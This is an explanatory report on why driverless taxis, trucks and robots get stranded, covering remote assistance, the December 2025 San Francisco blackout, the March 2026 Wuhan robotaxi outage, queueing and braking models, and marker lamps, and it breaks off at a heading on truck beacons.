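# How outsiders can identify, warn and take over stranded autonomous vehicles and robots

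## Why a stopped machine may be unable to ask for help

Driverless taxis, trucks and delivery robots travel on public streets with nobody on board who can take the controls. Their software handles most situations alone, but when it cannot, the machine usually slows or stops and sends a request over the mobile network to a person in an operations centre, who looks at its camera pictures and advises it. This requires a connection, an available person, a computer with power, and software that has detected the problem. If one of these is missing, the machine can remain in the road, sometimes with passengers inside, until people at the scene deal with it.

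### The basic terms

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The definitions in the text of the rules, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, are also useful outside California.

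An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, and watching and responding to the surroundings. It does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. Every system has an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions its maker designed it for.

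A fallback is the response to a failure that affects driving, or to leaving the design domain. In a vehicle without a driver, the system has to carry out the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition. The rules define this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not include where the vehicle stops, so a car in the middle lane of a fast road may meet it, just as a car at the kerb with its hazard lights on does.

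The rules therefore use a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless vehicle cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed publicly documented incidents and found many in which a vehicle had stopped as a precaution and then obstructed traffic or emergency crews. According to the paper, the minimal risk condition assumes that less movement means less danger and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. This is reasonable for a car with a faulty sensor on a quiet street, but not for one outside a fire station, where it could block fire engines.

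A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal while the automated driving system goes on driving, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Most American companies say they rely on assistance, although *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven of them by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Congress that some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a travel lane, but that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Remote assistance cannot move a stranded vehicle if its automated driving system has failed, because that system has to carry out the advice.

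### How a request for help normally runs

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence, developed with specialists in remote operation, vehicle automation, fleet operation and mobile networks. In ordinary service, nobody watches the car individually, but it continuously sends data such as its position to the control centre. When the driving system determines that it cannot go on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition, and automatically sends a request to a remote operator (an assistant or a remote driver). The car then stands still with its driving system switched on.

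The operator looks at the video, the vehicle data and a map. If the reason for the stop has gone, the operator clears the car to continue. If an object blocks the lane and the car cannot calculate a valid path, the operator suggests or approves a different manoeuvre, or drives the car remotely where the system allows it. If that fails, for example because the network is poor, the car stays where it is. As a last resort, the operator switches the driving system off. A fleet manager, who oversees all the vehicles, then sends a field operator to drive the car away or remove it.

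Wolf and colleagues had not yet tested this design in road service, and they assumed that the minimal risk manoeuvre always succeeds. But company descriptions agree with the first half of the design. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond to specific requests that the car initiates, and that the car can reject their advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes the same pattern for Aurora's driverless trucks, where a "trigger" from the truck brings in a specialist.

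Nobody outside the companies knows how often the sequence runs or fails. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry declined to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. California's new rules will fill part of this gap by requiring manufacturers testing driverless vehicles to report every immobilization monthly, including how long it lasted and how it ended. The listed endings include a command from a remote assistant, a remote driver, the company's own crew, a tow truck, and a first responder, such as a police officer or firefighter, driving the vehicle away.

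### Where the chain breaks

The most obvious reason a stopped machine can't ask for help is a lost connection, which may result from a dead spot, an overloaded mobile network or a fault in the company's own servers. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on main roads across the city of Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police put the number at more than 100 and gave the cause only as a "system malfunction". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published that July, puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that halted them where they were. The police statement neither confirms nor contradicts this explanation.

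The passengers' experience shows that a stopped car can still have a partial link. One passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, somebody answered that help was on the way, so at least one car could apparently still carry a voice call while it could not drive. According to the column, others waited nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police got them out.

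A car that has only lost its connection still has its sensors, brakes, steering, lights and speakers. It can finish its manoeuvre and leave the lane if its designers gave it the ability and permission to do so. According to Interiano, Aurora's truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responded "for whatever reason". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that several companies design for a similar response, but noted that the car must be able to get off the road without the guidance it is missing. The cars in Wuhan stayed in their lanes instead of pulling off the road.

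A stopped vehicle can also have a working connection but no free assistant to answer it. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough when requests are spread out. But if 700 cars send requests in the same minute and each takes one minute to answer, every assistant has a queue of ten, and the last cars wait about ten minutes wherever they stopped. Something similar happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when dark traffic signals caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" of requests (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

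In this case, all of the machine's functions still work. It can keep its request open, show its hazard lights, report its position and move as soon as an answer arrives. The shortage also affects people outside the car, because they are trying to reach the same company. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony that one member of the city's response teams spent nearly an hour on hold.

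A power failure or a crashed computer is more serious, since the automated driving system needs power and a working computer even to perform its fallback. California requires manufacturers to describe a "failure mitigation strategy" that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop when the system can neither drive nor complete the fallback. A vehicle that can no longer plan a path can hardly choose a good place to stop, so it will probably stop in its lane.

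What a stopped machine can still do depends on which parts have failed. The screen in the Wuhan car still displayed a malfunction message, so some of the electronics were working after the driving system failed. Wolf and colleagues note that remote driving may remain possible when no function of the driving system is available, though this needs a communication link, working cameras and powered steering and brakes. Without any power, the machine cannot send a message, light a lamp or play a recording. A person beside it then has to rely on its shape, its printed markings and any handles or controls that work mechanically, while the control centre has only the last position it received.

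The remaining break leaves the least trace, because the machine's software does not classify the situation as a problem and sends no request, even though the machine has power, a link and a working computer, and staff may be free. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, published a recall notice for 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. A machine also sends no request when it fails to recognise other people's emergencies. In one case that Tandon and colleagues collected, a delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), NHTSA wrote to the companies in July 2026 that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones and obstructing ambulances.

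Waymo states that its assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles, so a car that sends no request gets no attention from them. Other staff may still notice it. Wolf and colleagues propose a scheme in which the fleet manager looks for odd behaviour or readings that a car has not reported, and calls in an operator. One person watching a whole fleet will more easily spot a car that has not moved for ten minutes than one standing in front of an ambulance.

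Such a machine can still do everything, including drive off, which makes it awkward to approach. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that San Francisco police stopped in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward again, then stopped with its hazard lights on. To somebody in the street, a car waiting for an answer, one whose computer has crashed and one about to pull away may look much the same.

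### What outsiders may have to do, and who they are

Someone who comes upon a machine in this state may first have to identify the machine and its operator, and find out whether its driving system is on and whether anyone is inside. They may need to warn it of something its sensors or software have missed, such as a flooded road or a fire engine that needs the lane. They may also need to keep it stopped while people work around it, or move it out of the way.

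How much people can do for a stopped machine depends on their role. A bystander is anyone at the scene with no official role or training on the machine. A passenger is in a similar position but also has a screen and perhaps a help button. California defines first responders as law enforcement, fire department and emergency medical personnel. They have authority over traffic and often some training, but they may meet several makes of vehicle in one shift. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, told the Los Angeles Times that companies should standardize their procedures so that crews don't have to guess how to immobilize a car, open its doors or reach its remote staff. A remote operator knows the machine best but sees the scene only through its cameras.

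The table shows what each of them can typically do with a machine that still has power. Not every vehicle has an override, which is any outside command that replaces the machine's own decision.

| Outsider | Link | Identify | Warn | Stop | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Working | From markings and lights, or by calling the company | By calling the company | By asking the operator | By asking the operator |
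| Bystander | Down | From markings and lights | Only through what the sensors detect | Only with an emergency stop button, found on some robots | Rarely, and only a small robot |
| First responder | Working | As above, plus the company's published instructions | By emergency phone line or a message to the fleet | Through the operator or an override | Through the operator, an override, driving or towing |
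| First responder | Down | From markings, lights and instructions | By gestures, cones or flares, which the machine may not recognise | With an override that works offline, or by cutting the power | By driving it, if the controls allow, or towing |
| Remote operator | Working | From cameras and vehicle data | By advice to the driving system | By command | By advice, or by remote driving where available |
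| Remote operator | Down | Last known position only | No | No | Only by sending a crew |

When the link fails, the remote operator can do almost nothing and the people at the scene have to take over, but they may lose some of their own powers at the same time. The California DMV requires remote assistants to be able to let an emergency official move a vehicle that has an override. If that permission has to be sent over the network, an officer standing next to the car can't get it without a connection, and the car needs another way to verify that the officer is authorized to control it. The rules also require each company to publish instructions that enable first responders to clear the vehicle from the road "independently or in concert with" its remote staff. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a procedure that always needs the remote staff would comply.

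## What the machine does when no answer comes

If a driverless vehicle asks for help and no answer comes, its software follows its designers' rules for how long to wait and whether to then stand still, leave the lane or drive on. The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a rule that causes a small nuisance when one car applies it can block traffic across a city when several hundred apply it on the same evening.

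### Detecting the loss and choosing a response

A vehicle and its control centre typically exchange short messages at regular intervals, even when there is nothing to report. If no message arrives within a set time, the software treats the link as lost. If messages arrive late or the video breaks up, the link is only degraded, and a milder response may be enough. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues) cites earlier proposals to slow a vehicle as the delay grows, or to plan routes according to network coverage. These measures reduce the effects of a poor connection but cannot rule out a complete loss.

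A short set time makes the vehicle react to every brief dropout, but a long one lets a remotely driven car keep moving with nobody in control, covering 14 metres every second at 50 km/h. A car with an automated driving system can wait longer because it needs the link only when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. It can lose the connection in a tunnel and regain it at the far end with no effect on the trip.

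A separate setting determines how long a car waits for a person to answer when the link is working. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) describes cars that wait at an intersection until an assistant has dealt with their request. The filing gives no time limit after which a car would stop waiting and pull over. Aurora says its trucks make a safe manoeuvre by themselves if nobody responds.

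Once the wait is over, the car can brake in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place. Braking in the lane needs little more than working brakes, so the car can still do it after almost any failure. Pulling over needs sensors, steering and software that can find a free stretch of kerb or shoulder, and the car may have to cross another lane to get there. Driving on to a depot or car park needs the whole automated driving system and a route within that system's operational design domain.

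### The danger to the car behind

Brettin and colleagues, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examined what happens when a remotely driven car without an automated driving system brakes as soon as it loses its link to the remote driver. Nobody is driving the car at that point, and ordinary driver assistance cannot take over. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and lane-keeping systems need a person to supervise them. Many designs therefore stop the car immediately. A driver following behind cannot anticipate the stop because there is no red light, pedestrian or other visible reason for it.

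The team used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. They found about 186,000 moments when a car or van was clearly following another vehicle, and used the recorded speeds and distances as starting points for simulations. In each simulation, the front vehicle lost its link and braked at once, either at 3.41 metres per second squared, which the team chose as a compromise between normal and emergency braking, or at half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a delay of up to 2.5 seconds.

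The team ran every case with two models of the driver behind. In one, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after the delay. In the other, the "intelligent driver model" from traffic research, the driver keeps adjusting to the gap and the speeds, braking at up to the same rate. The table gives the share of starting situations that ended in a collision, as a range where the two models differ.

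| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front car brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 seconds | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The literature the paper cites uses reaction times of 2 to 2.5 seconds, so the lower rows matter most. The pattern arises because, when two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h with a 2-second delay, that is 28 metres. If the front car brakes half as hard and the driver behind still brakes fully, about 7 metres is enough. Many drivers in city traffic leave less than 28 metres.

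These percentages are not crash rates. Successive frames of the same two vehicles are nearly identical, so one driver who follows too closely is counted many times. All the situations come from a single street, and the simulation ignores steering. It also leaves out how often links fail and how often someone is close behind when they do. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than any single figure because both use the same situations and drivers. It indicates that braking strength makes a large difference, although even gentle braking leads to many collisions when reactions are slow.

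A car that brakes more gently travels further before it stops, so it is more likely to hit something in front or drift out of its lane. Researchers in Munich proposed a "free corridor", a projected path in front of the car that the remote driver must always keep clear, so that the car can follow it to a standstill if the link fails. A long corridor is hard to keep clear on a narrow street with parked cars, but a shorter one requires harder braking. The corridor also doesn't protect the traffic behind.

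In the scenario that Brettin and colleagues assess, the car behind may hit the front car at up to 50 km/h, and a heavy truck would make the consequences for its passengers much worse. Regulation is loose on this point. Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles require a system for a minimal risk manoeuvre, separate from automatic emergency braking, but do not specify what it must be able to do. The Law Commission of England and Wales noted that other traffic might hit a car that stops in its lane after losing its connection, and left it to developers to show that their system is safe enough.

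### Whether a stopped vehicle has reached minimal risk

J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary for driving automation and sorts systems into levels. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, as a car with nobody at the wheel needs to do.

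In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard before it counts as a minimal risk condition. He had been pressing for this for four years when Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco intersections in December 2025. Smith would class a car as level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. The distinction matters because a level 3 system depends on a human who is ready to take over, and an empty robotaxi has none on board.

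Tandon and colleagues come to a similar view from the incidents they collected. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The Austin cars left their lanes, or tried to, and still obstructed traffic, which is a problem for a simple version of Smith's proposal. Tandon and colleagues want cars to choose better places to stop and to understand gestures and spoken instructions from people at the scene. Their cases come from news reports and public records, which rarely mention stops that caused no trouble, so the cases cannot show how often stopping causes problems.

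People who defend stopping argue that it prevents crashes, and Tandon and colleagues accept that it reduces immediate crash risk. After the mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026, industry insiders described the halt as a deliberate safety strategy, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a car that no longer perceives its surroundings properly may cause more harm by moving. Tandon and colleagues' list includes a case in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. A rule requiring every car to clear the lane would force some impaired cars to move when they should not.

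Much of the disagreement depends on what has failed. If the driving system still works but the car has received no answer, stopping in the middle lane adds little safety and exposes the car to traffic from behind. If the sensors have failed, stopping there may be the best option left. A minimum standard could require more of a car that can still do more, although somebody would then have to verify afterwards what the car was able to do. Smith's post does not include wording for such a standard.

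### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without power (Fortune, 2025). According to Waymo's filing, the first traffic signals went dark around noon. Between then and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars spent time in the affected area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car should go. The company says this caused no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

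Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and attributed the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The later filing listed 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area, which California defines as a car standing for at least 120 seconds and unable to proceed without outside assistance. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the stops came from the 829 cars, an average of nearly two each. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give the failure rate at dark signals.

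More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED of 62 such retrievals, while SFCTA gives at least 63. Some of these cars were parked outside the flow of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car. The city's records show at least four incidents, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. The city thinks even its own count is too low, because crews in an emergency have little time to report parked cars.

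SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Its cars still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or parking place. Seven of the reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

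Three cases affected the fire department directly:

- A crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that more engines could get in.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a fire unit in Chinatown shortly after 5:30 p.m., although the city had already sent the companies two messages to keep out of the area.

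In the Chinatown case, a dispatcher who called Waymo's line for first responders was still on hold after ten minutes. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the line, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. State law now requires companies to answer within 30 seconds. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

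### A queue or a lost link

Soon after the event, Smith speculated that the cars might have lost their connection, since a blackout can also disable mobile phone masts. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly.

The published evidence suggests that the queue kept the cars waiting. Waymo's post and filing both describe a backlog, and neither mentions a lost connection. The timing also fits, because the trouble began when requests came in faster than staff could answer them, hours after the traffic signals went dark. Most of the stopped cars later drove on, which would have been unlikely for so many if no answers were reaching them. Some cars may still have lost their connection. The queue also does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge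 in requests.

To address this problem, Waymo added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there link dark signals to the outage and request confirmation less often. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

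Fewer requests mean shorter queues but also fewer human checks. Waymo introduced the confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". With fewer of them, the car more often decides on its own whether it is safe to enter a dark intersection. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often assistants prevented a mistake, and neither the post nor the filing includes that figure.

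### How a queue can stop half a fleet

An example with invented numbers, not Waymo's, shows why such a fleet can run well for hours and then stall. Suppose 800 cars are on the road during a blackout and each asks for help 12 times per hour of driving. Thirty-five agents can each clear 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds.

Together the agents can clear 35 × 120 = 4,200 requests an hour. If all 800 cars were driving, they would send 800 × 12 = 9,600. The queue therefore grows, but every car in the queue is standing still and sends no new requests. The growth ends when the cars still driving send exactly as many requests as the agents can clear:

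12 × (cars driving) = 4,200, so 350 cars are driving and 450 are stopped.

Dividing the 450 stopped cars by the 4,200 that the agents release per hour gives an average stop of 0.107 hours, or 6.4 minutes. The average car thus drives for five minutes and then stands for more than six. If all the cars start out moving, about 280 have stopped after five minutes and nearly 390 after ten.

The next table changes one number at a time. The counts of stopped cars include those that an agent is helping at that moment.

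| Requests per hour of driving | Agents | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 350 | 450 | 6.4 minutes |
| 12 | 70 | 700 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 6 | 35 | 700 | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| 3 | 35 | 780 | 20 | 30 seconds |

The original staff can easily handle 3 requests an hour, and their limit is about 5.5. The queue is barely noticeable until the rate passes that limit, when the number of stopped cars climbs steeply, so a moderate rise in difficulty can turn a normal evening into gridlock. Software that requests help less often is as effective as hiring more staff, and it takes effect on every car at once.

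The real blackout produced 1,593 long stops in eleven hours, far fewer than the example would. But the example leaves out the cars that get held up behind stopped ones and then need help too. It also leaves out poor sorting of requests, which Smith warns can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

### Wuhan

More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). Calls to the traffic police began at around 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars had got stuck over several hours, many of them at dark intersections, and most had moved on again.

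The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and otherwise reported only that all passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said in a video that the doors could be opened but that some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. The column by 凤凰网科技 adds that several drivers failed to avoid the stopped cars and ran into them from behind. Brettin and colleagues simulated this type of crash, though the crashes in Wuhan involved cars with an automated driving system.

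The column's explanation, that the cars lost their link to Baidu's servers, is still the most likely one. Customer service told the passenger who got through on the SOS button that there was a "network fault". Since that call worked, the fault may have been in Baidu's own systems rather than in the mobile network. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

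If the explanation is right, more staff would not have helped in Wuhan, because no answer could have reached the cars. The cars would have needed a better response of their own. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed on 16 June 2026, requires the automated driving system to make a reasonable response with its on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The word "reasonable" is open to the same dispute as "minimal risk", since a company could still argue that stopping in the lane was reasonable.

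The government treated the Wuhan outage as an industry-wide problem. On 14 April, three ministries called on cities across the country to inspect their driverless road tests and supervise emergency response more closely, according to The Bamboo Works. China also stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities were granting permits again by late July. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic, and one user found that orders in one of these districts went unanswered for a long time.

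### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Waymo's changes after the blackout dealt mainly with dark traffic signals, but on 4 July 2026 its cars had trouble with a crowd. Dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours. In a letter to the state, the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began, and asked that companies prove they can handle large events before they deploy.

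Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" when its robotaxis ran out of power in a San Francisco traffic jam. Its statement does not mention the mobile network, which large crowds can overload, so there is no good reason to count this as a case of lost connection. It does show that a driverless car can wait only as long as its battery lasts, because its computers and sensors use electricity even when it stands still. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot act on advice or drive away when the road clears. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to get the cars out of the way. A car could leave for a charger while it still has enough energy, but only before the traffic closes in.

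The cars also blocked one another. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of robotaxis at one corner near the park waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in such a line does not know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". Smith had seen the same thing in pictures of the December blackout, and suggested that operators may have to free particular cars before others. This is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Near the Presidio, a long queue of human drivers waited behind the robotaxis, and a resident watched them slowly realize that the cars in front were not going to move.

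## Lights, codes and radio signals that show a machine's state

The drivers who queued behind the robotaxis near the Presidio had no way to tell that the cars were stuck. Even if the operator's computers hold that information, people in the street can't use it unless something on the vehicle passes it on. A lamp, a label, a screen or a short-range radio message can do this without a mobile network. Each can carry only part of what a helper needs, and most depend on electricity.

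### What a helper needs to know

A helper needs to identify the machine and its operator, and find out whether its driving system is on, whether anyone is inside and why it stopped. They also need to know what could injure them, such as a damaged high-voltage battery, and how to free the machine, for example by using a brake release or calling the company.

The company's name, its phone number, the energy source and the location of any release control stay the same for years, so the company can print them on the vehicle. Whether the driving system is on, why the car stopped and how many people are inside can change within seconds, and only a powered device can keep that information up to date.

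The California DMV requires companies to publish instructions for first responders that cover most of these points, including how to recognise that a vehicle is driving itself, how to switch this mode off and how to confirm that it is off. The vehicle itself has to show much less. For driverless testing, it needs a visual indicator inside the cabin that shows when the automated driving system is engaged, and the company needs a way to give the owner's or operator's details to the police. The rules mention exterior marker lamps only as something the instructions must describe "if applicable". An officer may therefore have to walk up to the window to check whether the system is engaged, at the risk that the car pulls away.

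The federal government regulates vehicle design in the United States, and lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech note that federal law may override even the state's requirement for a cabin indicator.

### Hazard lights

Almost everyone recognises hazard lights, and drivers can see them from several hundred metres away at night. They also need little power. Four conventional 21-watt bulbs that are lit half the time use 42 watts on average, so a 500 watt-hour battery could run them for about 12 hours if nothing else drew on it. The same battery could run LEDs for longer. An electric car usually powers its lights from a small separate battery, which the main battery recharges, so the hazard lights may keep flashing for some time after the main battery is too low to drive the car.

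Hazard lights warn traffic to be careful, but they don't show a helper whether it is safe to stand in front of the car. A stranded robotaxi flashes them in the same way as a delivery van outside a shop.

### Turquoise lamps

A turquoise lamp shows whether the automated driving system is on. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025) is the latest revision of J3134, first issued in 2019. The document gives guidelines for how these lamps should perform and when they should switch on. It is a recommended practice, so companies do not have to follow it unless a law adopts it.

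California allows marker lamps on autonomous vehicles but does not require them. The governor signed the law, SB 480, on 6 October 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB480* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 480 (Autonomous vehicles 2025)* (2025), an autonomous vehicle "may be equipped" with marker lamps from 1 January 2026, and the lamps should follow J3134. The law defines a marker lamp as a device whose light indicates when an automated driving system is operating the vehicle.

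A lit lamp on a stationary car warns that the automated driving system is on and the car may move. It does not show whether the car is waiting for a traffic light or has been stuck for an hour. An unlit lamp is not a reliable sign of safety, because a human may be driving, somebody may have switched the system off, the car may have no power, or the maker may never have fitted lamps.

International rules are still in draft. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of specifications that an international group of lighting experts submitted to a UN task force in June, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory. The lamps would switch on automatically in fully automated mode, and nobody could switch them by hand. By 7 September, GTB had revised the draft to cover only vehicles that have the lamps, and to state tentatively that countries may still prohibit them. A proposal of the same date,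 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would require a steady light that dims only at night, so the lamp could not flash to show that the car is stuck.

The June draft would also set the brightness of front lamps at between 50 and 300 candela by day. Engineers who design signal lights for shipping assume that an observer needs about a thousandth of a lux to notice a light in full daylight. The light reaching an observer falls with the square of the distance, so a 50-candela lamp should be noticeable up to √(50 ÷ 0.001), or about 220 metres away, and a 300-candela lamp up to about 550 metres. The weakest permitted rear lamp, at 20 candela, would be noticeable up to about 140 metres. People have to be closer to recognise the colour, but these distances are ample for somebody deciding whether to approach.

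### Whether people understand the colour

A marker lamp is useful only if people know what it means. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith doubts that the public broadly associates turquoise with automated driving. Smith found turquoise lights on new cars from more than one manufacturer in a Chinese shopping mall, although the cars had only driver assistance and needed constant human supervision. If such cars become common, a police officer will no longer be able to tell from the colour whether a car can drive itself. Similar confusion is possible in Japan, where regulations do not prohibit blue-green lamps on conventional vehicles, according to Abe, Kato and colleagues. They studied whether changes in brightness could distinguish the real marker lamps, but the steady light in the September proposal would rule out this solution.

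Most of the research concerns moving cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) describes a test on a public road to find out whether pedestrians would notice a car's signals and react differently. Researchers hid a human driver behind windows that let through only 2.5% of the light. The car carried a marker for automated mode and signals for slowing down, standing still and being about to move. A light that indicates an imminent start would also help anyone standing near the bumper of a stranded car. But the signal for standing still was the same whether the car had paused for a pedestrian or could not continue.

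Mercedes-Benz has tested turquoise lamps on cars whose automated system still needs a driver ready to take over. The California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) records a permit for the company to study how other road users respond to them. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports strong interest and positive feedback in the company's customer studies, but the company has an interest in the result, and positive feedback doesn't show that people understand the lamps. The lamps are also meant to let police see why the person in the driver's seat is watching a film.

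Supporters want the lamps to be visible from all sides. Experts from France and Japan backed this at a UN meeting, for the benefit of pedestrians as well as police (TF AVSR, *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp*, 2025). The German motoring club ADAC (2025) also argues that people should be able to tell when gestures and eye contact with the person inside will have no effect, which is useful to somebody trying to wave a stranded robotaxi out of the way. People could learn this from a uniform lamp over time, as they learned what brake lights mean, but only if makers everywhere use the same colour for the same thing.

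### Beacons for driverless trucks

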